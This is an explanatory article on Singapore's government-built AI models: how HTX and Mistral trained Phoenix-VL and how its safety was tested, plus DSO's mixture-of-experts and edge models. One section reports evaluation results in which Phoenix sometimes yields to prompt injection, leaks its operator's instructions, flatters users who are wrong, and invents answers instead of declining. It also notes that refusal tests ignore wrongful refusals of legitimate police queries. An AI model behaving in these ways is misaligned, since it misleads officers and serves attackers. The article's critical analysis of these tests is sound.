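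The team also used model merging, averaging the weights of several copies saved near the end of training. Each copy has slightly different random errors, and averaging tends to cancel them out. Ray and colleagues tested various combinations of the last few copies and kept the best one.

### How much computing it took

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For continued pretraining, this gives

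6 × (123 × 10^9 parameters) × (10^12 tokens) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 operations.

Ray and colleagues ran this stage on a cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips on their own premises, but they don't say how many chips they used or how long it took. The speed of the hardware still allows an estimate of the GPU time. EP&T Magazine's *NVIDIA launches next-gen AI supercomputer* (2024) gives the peak speed of a GB200 system as 11.5 × 10^18 operations a second. Such a system has eight racks, and Supermicro's *AI SuperCluster* lists 72 GPUs per rack, so each of the 576 GPUs has a peak speed of about 20 × 10^15 operations a second.

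The peak is far above the speed of real training because it applies to four-bit numbers and counts a shortcut that skips zeros. The estimate below assumes that the team trained with 16-bit numbers, which divides the speed by four, and without the shortcut, which halves it again to 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. It also assumes that the GPUs reached 40% of this speed, a good result for a large training run. Each GPU would then have done about 10^15 useful operations a second, and the whole stage would have taken 7.4 × 10^8 GPU-seconds, or roughly 205,000 GPU-hours.

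The job would take about 119 days on one rack and about 15 on all eight. At 20% efficiency the times would double, while 8-bit arithmetic could almost halve them. A government agency with one large cluster could therefore do the job easily, though one with only a few servers could not. Hardware failed several times, and the team kept at least one spare machine in the cluster to take over.

Computer Weekly reports that Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3-32B model on 36 trillion tokens. Training a 123-billion-parameter model from scratch on that many tokens would take 36 times the computing of Phoenix's trillion tokens, or nearly 12 years on that single rack. By the same rule, Phoenix still took about 40 times as much computing as one version of SEA-LION, which its developers made by training Qwen3-32B on a little over 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages.

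### Longer documents and a larger teacher

Continued pretraining used passages of at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Short passages require less computation because the work of comparing every token with every earlier one grows with the square of the length. But an investigation file or an act of Parliament can be much longer, so the team trained the model on another 250 billion tokens that included many long documents. It also used a technique called YaRN to rescale the signals that mark each token's position in the text. The limit rose to 131,072 tokens, or nearly 100,000 words. Short texts served as the replay data in this stage.

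The team then used instruction tuning to teach the model to answer questions rather than just continue text. The training data was about 15 billion tokens of conversations, summaries and questions about documents, plus roughly 10% replay data. Only the assistant's side of each conversation counted towards the loss, so that the model wouldn't learn to imitate the people asking.

In both stages, Phoenix (the "student") also learned from a stronger model (the "teacher") through distillation. The main teacher was Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters. In this design, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the model uses only 41 billion parameters per token.

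Take the sentence "The officer inspected the traveller's passport." Ordinary training tells the student only that "passport" is the right last word. The teacher might give "passport" a probability of 60%, "luggage" 25% and "visa" 10%. If the student learns to match those figures, it also learns that luggage and visas are reasonable things to inspect, which a single correct answer can't convey. In instruction tuning, Ray and colleagues combined the two lessons in a weighted sum, which in its usual form is

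total loss = (1 − α) × loss against the text + α × loss against the teacher.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the teacher has. Phoenix's starting weights came from Mistral, and distillation from a second Mistral model also shaped how it answers.

### From "Playground" to "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground"

The fourth stage drew most on local knowledge. Software that captions photographs tends to miss what a Singaporean would notice. In examples from Ray and colleagues, a generic caption might read "Playground" where a local would write "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground", a well-known landmark, or "Fire Engine" where a civil defence officer would write "Electric Pump Ladder". The team hired local annotators to rewrite such captions using their own knowledge and web searches. The annotators followed a written playbook, and the team compared different annotators' work to catch mistakes.

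For law and policy, the team collected documents from verified public databases and had large language models write difficult questions and answers based only on those documents. For example, a model might receive a section of a traffic law and write a question about when a driver must stop after an accident. A filter then discarded any answer that went beyond the source. This is a cheap way to produce a lot of training material, but Phoenix would learn any mistake the filter missed as fact.

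The team trained the model on this material in two steps. The first step used 30% image-text pairs and 70% text. The team trained the vision encoder along with the language part, after finding that this improved the model's knowledge of local scenes. In the second step, they froze the encoder to preserve what it had learned and trained only the language part on the remaining text. Both steps included replay data.

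Mistral AI says HTX refined the Phoenix models on its proprietary data, while Ray and colleagues describe public sources for the legal and policy questions. Both can be true, but much of Phoenix's knowledge of Singapore evidently comes from public documents.

Preference training, the last stage, adjusted the model towards the answers that human reviewers preferred. It also reduced the share of responses in which the model never stopped writing to 3.8%.

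### What the model knows about Singapore

The team wrote four tests of local knowledge. SG-Multimodal asks about pictures of Singapore, SG-Gov covers all 16 government ministries, SG-Legal covers statutes, and HT-Lexicon covers the language and procedures of the Home Team. Each model had one attempt per question, with no examples to follow and no web search. The scores are percentages:

| Model (developer) | SG-Multimodal | SG-Gov | SG-Legal | HT-Lexicon |
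|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium (HTX and Mistral) | 75.1 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 64.3 | 80.1 | 61.4 | 86.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | no images | 79.7 | 59.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | no images | 73.0 | 55.2 | 76.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 67.2 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 76.7 |
| GLM-4.5V (Z.ai) | 51.0 | 70.2 | 48.8 | 74.5 |

Phoenix has the best average on all four tests, with a 25-point lead in law. On HT-Lexicon, the test closest to officers' work, it leads Nemotron by less than two points. Phoenix trails other models in some departments. On police questions, it scored 91.0% to Nemotron's 91.5%. On prisons, it scored 87.3%, while Nemotron, Qwen 3.5 and an older and larger Qwen 3 model all scored about 90%. Phoenix did best on immigration and checkpoints, with 98.7% against Nemotron's 92.7%.

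Most of the measured gain in law came late in training. Ray and colleagues also tested Phoenix after instruction tuning, when it had been trained on more than 1.25 trillion tokens but not yet on the special Singapore material. It scored 76.7% on SG-Legal then, and domain training added almost ten points. On SG-Gov, its score rose from 83.7% to 92.7%, which more than halved the errors. On HT-Lexicon it had scored 85.0%, less than Nemotron and Qwen 3.5, neither of which was specially trained for Singapore. Training on the 22 billion tokens of domain data, under 2% of the total, put Phoenix ahead.

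HTX might therefore have achieved much of the same result at lower cost without the trillion-token stage. That stage may have helped the model learn more from the domain data by giving it a better grasp of the region. The tests can't show whether it did, because Ray and colleagues publish no Singapore scores for the original Mistral Medium 3.1 and did not try the domain data on a model that had skipped the earlier stage.

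The developers also wrote the tests. HTX says it created HT-Lexicon with Mistral, so the companies behind the rival models had no opportunity to prepare for it. The team removed passages from its pretraining data that shared runs of words with the tests, which guards against simple memorisation. But this filter can't catch a practice question that covers the same section of an act in different words, and both SG-Legal and the domain training drew on Singapore's statutes. Training on the statutes is reasonable if the aim is for the model to learn them, but it means part of the lead reflects practice on very similar material.

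The ban on searching also favours Phoenix. It matches how HTX runs the model, but HTX could have given Nemotron or Qwen a local copy of the statutes. Ray and colleagues did not test that arrangement, which would probably have narrowed the legal gap a lot.

### What it gave up elsewhere

Giam describes Phoenix's general reasoning as comparable to that of leading frontier systems. The technical report doesn't support this. Ray and colleagues compared Phoenix with four of the five rivals on 16 general tests, leaving out GPT-OSS. Phoenix came first in two, reading comprehension in Malay and in Tamil. Qwen 3.5 won 13 and GLM-4.5V won one. These are some of the results, again in per cent:

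| Test | Phoenix | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, Malay | 92.7 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| Reading comprehension, Tamil | 84.5 | 82.8 | 69.9 |
| Reading comprehension, Chinese | 93.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| University-level questions about images (MMMU) | 60.8 | 61.2 | no images |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench-v2) | 50.2 | 65.2 | no images |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.5 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
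| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 86.6 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 50.0 | 95.6 | 81.9 |
| Programming (LiveCode) | 32.4 | 42.8 | 41.3 |

The language results are good, and the Tamil score is especially useful because Tamil is an official language of Singapore. In science and mathematics, Phoenix came last of all five models. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs of everyday scenes, it also came last of the four models that can handle images. That result matters more for a model meant for public safety work than a poor score in competition mathematics.

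These losses in mathematics and science seem to come mainly from Phoenix's starting model, Mistral Medium 3.1, rather than from learning about Singapore. The team compared the two models after instruction tuning, and replay seems to have mostly preserved the original's abilities. Phoenix scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86.0% for the original. Programming improved slightly, and translation from English into Tamil rose from 27.7 to 36.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a human. The one clear loss was on mathematical problems with pictures, where the score fell from 73.8% to 66.1%. The team made this comparison before the last two stages of training, so it would miss any harm from those stages.

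Phoenix is competitive for its size, as Ray and colleagues describe it, only if size means total parameters. Phoenix uses all of its language parameters for every token, while the rivals closest in size are mixtures of experts, which use only some of theirs. Qwen 3.5 uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters per token, Nemotron uses 12 billion, and GPT-OSS uses 5 billion. Phoenix therefore needs roughly 10 to 25 times as much computation per token as these three.

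Phoenix's starting model, Mistral Medium 3.1, has also become dated. HTX called it a flagship in November 2025, but eleven months later Mistral released Large 4, which Ang reports has a trillion parameters, about eight times as many as Phoenix. HTX can reuse its data, captions and tests with a newer model, but it can't transfer the weights and would have to repeat the training.

### What officers use it for

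Officers mainly use Phoenix through Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot. In *The NGINE behind HTX’s AI ambitions*, Chew (2025) listed Teammate among the first applications in development on HTX's NGINE system and wrote that it could handle data of higher classification. HTX launched Teammate on 26 January 2026, three months before the new Phoenix was ready. HTX's *How the Home Team AI Suite is powering a smarter public service* describes Teammate as helping with daily administration, such as writing e-mails and summarising documents.

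Mistral AI makes more ambitious claims. It describes officers using its technology to summarise incident reports, social media and sensor feeds, and responding faster to events as a result. In the same account, Ang Chee Wee, HTX's chief AI officer, says the partnership has greatly improved officers' productivity. Neither Mistral nor Ang gives a figure for time saved or cases solved.

The published usage figures are modest. Giam said that by 8 June, about six weeks after its launch, Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium had processed "millions of tokens" through Teammate and received thousands of requests from programs written by Home Team developers. If each request and each reply were 1,000 tokens long, as Ray and colleagues assumed in their speed tests, five million tokens would be only 2,500 exchanges. The team's preferred set-up, with four Nvidia B200 GPUs, writes 45 tokens a second for each of 64 simultaneous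 users, so it could produce five million tokens in about half an hour. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the model would have been idle for most of those six weeks.

Use may well have grown since. Giam reports that by June HTX had nearly 300 AI scientists and engineers, had released 10 AI applications to the Home Team and planned 30 more before the end of the year, though some of them may not use Phoenix. Yeo Shun Yi, the technical product manager for Phoenix, says officers should treat its output as a draft, because it can still make mistakes, and make the final decisions themselves.

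## Who decides how a government's own model behaves?

The Phoenix team set the rules for the model's behaviour in an internal policy document, after consulting unnamed "key stakeholders". Mistral also influenced how Phoenix behaves in practice by supplying the starting model and the method of preference training, as did the human annotators who ranked answers and a second model that judged the answers Phoenix wrote during training.

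### The rules

In the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report*, Ray and colleagues call their safety framework "institutionally aligned", meaning it follows Singapore's laws and public institutions. They argue that widely used frameworks, such as Anthropic's work on helpfulness and harmlessness, cover general behaviour but not local rules. Their framework centres on a Model Policy Document, which sets limits on what the model may do. They do not publish the document, so their tests are the best guide to what it contains.

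Judging by the tests, Phoenix is meant to refuse harmful requests about images, even from someone who claims official clearance. It should base its answers to legal questions on Singapore's statutes, including the penal code, and its answers about the Home Team on the departments' own accounts of their functions and procedures. It should stay neutral on politics, which includes not dismissing the user's views.

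Phoenix should also decline eight kinds of question that it can't answer from memory, including those that require a web search, live data, an operational database or private information, and those about events after its training. If an officer asks how long the queue at a checkpoint is right now, the model should reply that it doesn't have that information.

The test for this sorts questions only into those to answer and those to decline. It lacks a category for questions that deserve an answer with a warning, even though the best reply to many legal questions would be the rule plus a reminder that it may have changed.

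### How preference training works

Phoenix's last training stage used Online Direct Preference Optimization. It is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. Phoenix receives a prompt and writes two answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
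2. A judge estimates the probability that one answer is better than the other.
3. The training program makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely, compared with a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy from before this stage.
4. The updated Phoenix writes the next pair.

The fourth step makes the method "online". Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, which may contain mistakes the current model no longer makes and miss the ones it does. The basic loss is

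loss = −E[ ln σ( β ln(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

where:

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the other ("losing") one;
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and θ stands for its parameters;
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model;
- β is a positive number, and a higher β holds the model closer to the reference;
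- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- E is the average over all prompts and pairs.

Suppose an officer asks for a summary of a burglary report, and the judge prefers three clear sentences to a rambling page. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the short answer and halves that of the long one, and β is 0.1, the expression inside σ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues show that the adjustment is largest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. The comparison with the reference keeps the model from drifting into strange text the judge can't assess reliably.

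The Phoenix team changed this loss to take account of the judge's doubts. It took the method from *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on Mistral's small models, which describes the change in words. If d stands for the whole expression inside σ, and p for the judge's probability that the first answer is better, the description amounts to

loss = −[ p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln σ(−d) ].

This loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so it pushes d towards 0.2 when the judge is 55% sure and towards 2.9 when the judge is 95% sure. The basic loss has no such target, so it would treat a near-tie exactly like a clear win.

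Mistral's recipe also counts any answer stuck in an endless loop as the loser. If the Phoenix team kept that rule, it probably explains much of the drop in responses that never stopped.

### Who did the judging

People and a model both judged answers in the 5-billion-token training mixture, but Ray and colleagues don't say how much each contributed. Human annotators ranked one part of the data in advance, and the team trained on those rankings with a version of the loss that allows for a small chance that the annotator was wrong. A pairwise reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, judged the answers that Phoenix wrote during training. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the usual reason for using an automatic judge, which is that human feedback on every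 new pair would cost too much.

Ray and colleagues say the annotators used six criteria but list seven: language quality, succinctness, clarity, structure and formatting, instruction following, creativity, and avoidance of harm. Only avoidance of harm is about safety, and none of the criteria is about Singapore. Giam calls the people who taught Phoenix its preferences "trained personnel", but neither account gives their number, employer or nationality.

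This stage therefore seems to have taught Phoenix general good behaviour more than Singaporean norms. On Collie, a test of following precise writing instructions, its score rose from 42.2% after instruction tuning to 47.5% after this stage. Ray and colleagues describe the policy document as governing the tests, but they don't say that the annotators or the reward model used it. Much of Phoenix's behaviour on sensitive questions may well come from Mistral's original model and the larger Mistral model used as its teacher.

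### The safety tests

The team used language models to write open-ended test questions, based on reference material about Singapore's government and law. It then graded the answers with fixed text-matching rules and with a "large frontier" language model, which it doesn't name. For several of the general tests, it adapted Bloom, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated behaviour tests. These are the main results:

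| Test | What Phoenix should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal safeguards | refuse harmful requests about images | refused 97.6% |
| Abstention | decline unanswerable questions | declined 73.6% |
| Sycophancy (average of two tests) | stick to the facts when the user is wrong or deluded | failed in 28.5% |
| Prompt injection | resist attempts to override its instructions | failed in 6% |
| System prompt leakage | keep its operator's instructions secret | failed in 8% |
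| Legislative grounding | recite statutes word for word | 0.619 out of 1 |

Ray and colleagues don't give the number of questions in any of these tests, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A refusal rate of 97.6% could come from 976 refusals out of 1,000 requests or 41 out of 42. In the second case, the true rate could plausibly be below 90%.

The image test gave the model harmful requests both directly and under four kinds of pressure. The user might claim a professional credential, plead an emergency, describe a plausible local operation or present the request as academic speculation. Phoenix did well, but the score counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. Police officers have good reasons to ask about photographs of weapons and drugs, and the test doesn't measure how often Phoenix wrongly refuses them.

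The abstention test is better designed because it includes questions that the model should answer. Its "honesty" score averages the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines and the share of answerable questions that it doesn't decline. A model that answered everything would score 0.5, and Phoenix scored 0.869. Phoenix declined only 73.6% of the unanswerable questions, so it must have declined almost none of the answerable ones. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because even a model with that rate and no wrong refusals would score 0.868.

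Phoenix therefore tried to answer more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined. Giam's claim that the model will say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure is too generous. Ray and colleagues say they built the model for settings where inventing an answer is strictly worse than refusing, so HTX would do better to accept some unnecessary refusals in return for fewer invented answers.

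The sycophancy result is also weak, although Ray and colleagues present it as a strength and find Phoenix roughly level with leading models. In one of the two tests, users press the model to accept a factual error, and in the other they describe fantastical beliefs. An officer who insists on a misremembered power of arrest is much like the user in the first test.

The prompt-injection score matters because Mistral says officers use its technology to summarise social media, where anyone can plant text addressed to the model. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who made 12 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

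The law test calls for caution for a different reason. Its score compares the sets of distinct words in the two texts and ignores their order. Suppose an act reads "a person shall not enter" and the model writes "a person shall enter". All four of the model's words appear in the act and only one of the act's five words is missing, so the model scores 0.89 for a rule that means the opposite. Ray and colleagues know that small changes can alter a law's meaning, and they define a stricter measure that counts every wrong, missing or added word. They use it in later training but publish only the lenient score.

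### The Home Team benchmark

In November 2025, HTX listed "HT-Lexicon, an AI Safety benchmark tailored to Home Team context" among its joint work with Mistral. It is unclear whether HT-Lexicon is the safety benchmark or a separate item. In April 2026, HTX mentioned joint "AI safety benchmarks" without naming any. The technical report uses HT-Lexicon only to test knowledge. Phoenix's high score on it is evidence that the model understands terms as prison officers use them, but not that it would refuse a dangerous request.

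A separate test, SG Home Team Alignment, is meant to cover the services' values as well as their functions. A larger language model picks keywords from an official answer, keeping verbs such as "prosecutes" and dropping vague ones such as "manages". Half of Phoenix's score depends on how many of the keywords it uses and half on whether they come in the official order. If a procedure has four steps and Phoenix lists them all but swaps two neighbouring ones, it gets full marks for the first half and three quarters for the second, or 0.875 overall.

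That is a sensible way to check an evacuation procedure but a poor test of values, because an answer can contain every official keyword and still show bad judgement. Ray and colleagues give no figure for this test when they discuss the results.

### Contested questions

The best argument for state control is that somebody has to set a model's limits, and a foreign company sets them for the general public. A commercial model might refuse to describe how smugglers hide drugs in a car, which a customs officer needs to know. Chan Tsan, HTX's chief executive, calls sovereign AI "non-negotiable" in public safety, according to Giam. An agency that answers to Singapore's Parliament also has a better claim to set those limits for Singapore's police than a company in San Francisco or Paris.

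HTX can also examine its model far more closely than a customer can examine a closed one. Mistral AI says it shared the weights and that HTX keeps control of the models. Nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its 123 billion weights, but HTX can test the model as often as it likes, study its internal signals and retrain it to correct bad behaviour. Wang Jia Le, an HTX engineer, told HTX's own publication that training on in-house material brings "greater customisation and explainability". The gain in explainability is only partial because Phoenix inherited so much from Mistral.

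The same control would let the government decide what the model says about disputed policies. Singapore has the death penalty for drug trafficking, for example, and the Home Affairs ministry defends it as a deterrent. If an officer asks Phoenix whether the death penalty deters trafficking, a neutral answer would be that researchers disagree, while an answer modelled on ministry documents might present deterrence as settled. The team listed a test for political bias but gives no score for it in its discussion. Ray and colleagues describe no questions about disputed policies, so there is no evidence that HTX has biased the model in either direction.

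How much this matters depends on who uses Phoenix. Police officers already work under official policy, so a chatbot that repeats it to them does little harm. But Ray and colleagues intend the model for the wider public sector, and they warn that an overly agreeable model could entrench confirmation bias when officials draft policy. A model trained heavily on a government's own documents carries a similar risk even if it isn't overly agreeable, because it may repeat the ministry's assumptions when officials ask it to find weak points in a policy.

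### Who can check the model

Oversight of Phoenix is mostly internal. In *Launch of AI TechXplore*, Teo cited the Home Affairs ministry's revised AI governance framework, an accompanying playbook, and HTX's WhiteBox platform for testing AI systems. These controls are useful, but HTX belongs to the same ministry as the police and prison services that use its products, so testers there have little incentive to publish embarrassing results.

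The air gap explains only part of the secrecy. It keeps outsiders off officers' machines, but HTX could put a second copy of the model, without any confidential material, on a public server. Singapore already lets anyone try SEA-LION on a public website, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. HTX could fairly object that a public copy would let criminals practise attacks on a model the police rely on, and that Phoenix may have learned sensitive details in training.

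Neither objection applies to publishing the number of test questions, the name of the model that graded the answers, or the parts of the policy document on politics and disputed laws. For the rest, HTX could let independent researchers with security clearance run their own tests on its premises and publish the scores.

A British white paper on police reform from January 2026 proposes a more modest kind of openness, a public registry of how police forces use AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Law and Order*. A similar registry in Singapore would show citizens which decisions Phoenix has a part in, though they would still have to rely on HTX's account of how the model behaves.

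## What is Mistral building with Singapore's defence laboratory?

DSO National Laboratories and Mistral have built a multilingual language model for use on DSO's own premises and are now working on small models for autonomous systems in the field. The multilingual model is a mixture of experts, like Mistral Large 3. Both projects are part of a wider partnership between Mistral and Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF).

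### How the partnership began

The partnership began in 2024, when the ministry wrote to Mistral, then a 20-person company, and the message landed in the spam folder, as Geoff Soon told Ang. The ministry was already working with France on military AI. It had set up a joint research laboratory with France in 2023, led by the National University of Singapore and the French National Centre for Scientific Research, according to a speech published by MINDEF (2025).

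Mistral, the defence ministry, DSO and DSTA announced their work together at a defence technology summit in Singapore in March 2025, a few weeks after Mistral opened its office there. DSTA buys and develops technology for the armed forces. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the aim was to improve the forces' "sense-making and decision support capabilities" in areas such as mission planning. Sense-making means working out what is happening from many reports, images and messages.

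Under the agreement, the partners would fine-tune Mistral's existing language models and would develop a new mixture-of-experts model with help from AI Singapore, the national AI research programme. By April 2026, Mistral was describing the development work as covering new "models", in the plural.

Gayle Chan, a deputy chief executive of DSTA, said at the time that mission planners must analyse vast amounts of data under severe time pressure. For example, an officer planning to fly troops to an island might need weather reports, fuel tables, intelligence on air defences and notes from earlier exercises. A language model could find the relevant passages and draft a comparison of two routes. The ministry also needed to run the models on its own premises, on networks without internet access.

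Other software can also save planners time. In October 2026, Singapore's air force tested a Helicopter Decision Support System during an exercise in Australia, and it cut flight planning from two hours to 20 minutes (Wong, 2026, *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning*). Its developers still plan to add machine learning. Mistral's models will therefore have to improve on good conventional software, and Mistral has published no comparable figure for them.

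DSTA has avoided relying on one supplier. It built its assistant, Gaia, to switch to whichever language model suits the task, according to Malay Mail (2025). It also has American partners for autonomous flight. At the March 2025 summit, it announced work with the defence company Anduril on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

DSTA's *News Releases* dates its expanded agreement with Mistral on drone navigation and AI agents to 18 June 2026. The agreement probably came too soon after the American order of 12 June to be a response to it. The work on agents includes methods to evaluate, monitor and govern them. According to FCC Singapore's *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents*, DSTA contributes operational data and military use cases, and Mistral contributes research and its general models.

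### Why DSO wanted to train its own model

DSO has more than 1,800 engineers and scientists. Chieu Hai Leong, who leads its language model research, says in Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* that the laboratory has always wanted to be able to train such models "from the ground up". DSO wants AI that keeps working whatever happens to an outside vendor or a supply chain.

This is more ambitious than HTX's work on Phoenix. HTX started from an existing Mistral model and depends on Mistral or someone else for a newer one. A laboratory that can train from scratch can replace its model when it likes and choose the languages and documents used from the start of training.

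Languages matter to DSO because most models are much better at English than at the languages of Singapore's neighbours. *SEA-LION* (2025), a paper from AI Singapore, attributes this to most research and development on language models centring on English. The SEA-LION models cover 11 languages, including Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese. A defence analyst in Singapore probably needs most of them, since a neighbouring army's statement or a post about a border incident may never appear in English. But the two models in the paper build on Llama and Gemma, from the American companies Meta and Google, so adopting them would not have taught DSO how to train a model from scratch.

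DSO's team had been pretraining its own models for years but had not trained a mixture-of-experts model at scale. It had concluded that the next generation of language models would depend on this design. Mistral had already built such models and run them for customers. Chieu says published research often lags behind what works in practice, so DSO could not learn how to do this from papers alone.

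### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer has dozens of layers, each with an attention mechanism followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the model's parameters. In a "dense" model such as Phoenix, every token uses all of them.

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with several separate networks, called experts. It also adds a router, a very small network that chooses among them. For each token:

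1. The router gives every expert a score.
2. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, while the others do nothing.
3. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight based on its score, and adds the results together.

In a common version, the formulas are

s_i = w_i · x

g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_{j ∈ T} e^(s_j)

y = Σ_{i ∈ T} g_i E_i(x)

where:

- x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the experts;
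- w_i is a list of numbers that the router has learned for expert i, and s_i is that expert's score;
- T is the set of experts with the highest scores, often two to eight of them;
- g_i is the weight of expert i, and the weights of the chosen experts add up to 1;
- E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and y is the combined output.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the token "runway", the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so it picks the first two. The first expert's weight is e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) ≈ 0.73 and the second's is 0.27. The output is therefore 0.73 E_1(x) + 0.27 E_2(x). The next token may go to a different pair, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

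The word "expert" is slightly misleading because nobody assigns each network a subject, such as aviation or Malay. The router and the experts learn together, and they often end up dividing the work more by type of word or punctuation than by subject.

### What the design saves, and what it doesn't

Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters, or about 6%, for each token. The 41 billion include the parts every token needs, such as attention. At two operations per parameter, that is about 82 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would do 1.35 trillion, more than 16 times as many.

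The saving applies to training as well. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training on a trillion tokens takes

6 × (41 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

That is a third of the computing Phoenix required for the same number of tokens, although Mistral Large 3 is more than five times as large.

It doesn't save memory, however. The router can pick any expert for the next token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 3 takes up 675 gigabytes, compared with 123 for Phoenix. That would nearly fill the four B200 GPUs the Phoenix team preferred for its model. Leaving the experts on a disk until the router picks them would be very slow. A fast drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need about four seconds to load 41 gigabytes, and it might have to load most of that again for the next token.

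A cloud company can spread the cost of the memory over thousands of customers, whose tokens keep all the experts in use. An air-gapped site with ten users has to buy the same memory and leaves most of it idle. The design therefore suits a central defence data centre much better than a field command post.

It is also hard to train. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If one expert does slightly better early on, the router sends it more tokens, it improves further, and the others may learn almost nothing. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

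penalty = α N Σ_i f_i P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small number that sets the penalty's strength. If four experts share the tokens equally, N Σ f_i P_i equals 1. If one expert gets all the tokens and all the probability, it rises to 4. If α is too low, some experts go unused, but if it is too high, the router spreads tokens evenly even when one expert would handle them better.

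Large models add an engineering problem, because the experts sit on different chips. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back in every layer, and one overloaded chip can delay all the others. A team that has trained only small versions on a few chips will have little experience of this. DSO has not said which of these problems it needed help with, but they make it plausible that Mistral's experience saved DSO a lot of time.

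### The model they built

The two teams worked in a shared development environment, which according to Mistral sped up testing and feedback. They used Mistral's own model development tools. Mistral later built these into Forge, the system it now sells to clients that want to train custom models on their own data. AI Singapore helped provide the language material for training, though neither partner has said how much there was or how they divided it among languages.

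Mistral says the finished model delivered "leading performance in its class" on tests of Southeast Asian languages and met the threshold DSO had set for operational use. It doesn't give the scores or the threshold, or name the tests or the rival models. HTX and Mistral published far more about Phoenix.

"In its class" is especially vague for a mixture of experts, because the class could be based on the model's total parameters or on the number it uses per token. A model with 40 billion parameters that uses 4 billion per token should easily beat a dense model with 4 billion, which does the same amount of work per token but can store much less knowledge. Beating a dense model with 40 billion would be much more impressive. Mistral hasn't published the size of DSO's model.

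The tests also covered languages, while the partnership's stated purpose is to support military decisions. A model can translate an Indonesian report perfectly and still fail to detect that the plan it is helping with leaves a helicopter short of fuel. DSO has good reasons to keep its military tests secret, but it could publish the model's scores on public language tests, which would reveal little about operations.

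The best evidence that the project worked is that DSO, whose large technical staff can judge a model for itself, has started a second phase with Mistral. Chieu also says the collaboration gave the laboratory practical knowledge, and Mistral says DSO can now build more by itself. To prove that, DSO would have to train a later model without Mistral.

### Small models for machines in the field

In the second phase, DSO and Mistral want to build small reasoning models that run "at the edge", on autonomous systems in the field. Edge computing happens on or near the device instead of in a distant data centre. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which usually helps with problems that have several parts.

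DSO has not said what the systems will do. One possible use is a drone that searches a coast for survivors. If a storm blocks its planned route, a reasoning model might choose a new one based on the remaining battery, the areas not yet searched and the drone's orders. Separate, much faster software would keep the drone level, because a language model is too slow to correct for gusts.

Singapore has a strong reason to want such machines. In February 2026 it expanded its work with Shield AI, an American company that makes software for autonomous aircraft. The announcement, published by ASDNews (2026), presents autonomy as a way to make a country's military strength independent of its population size, which in Singapore is declining. Ng Chad-Son, DSTA's chief executive at the time, said being able to develop such autonomy independently was a priority.

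Memory is the tightest limit on what a small machine can run. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, which a small onboard computer can hold. But the computer has to read nearly all of a dense model's parameters from memory for every token it generates. If it reads 100 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 25 tokens a second. At that rate, reasoning through 1,000 tokens would take 40 seconds, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 600 metres.

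A model with 2 billion parameters would finish in 10 seconds but would probably reason less well. A possible compromise is a mixture of experts with 8 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are in use at a time. It would generate text about as fast as the smaller model but take up as much memory as the larger one. DSO and Mistral have not said whether the new models will use this design. They could also use distillation, with DSO's larger model as the teacher.

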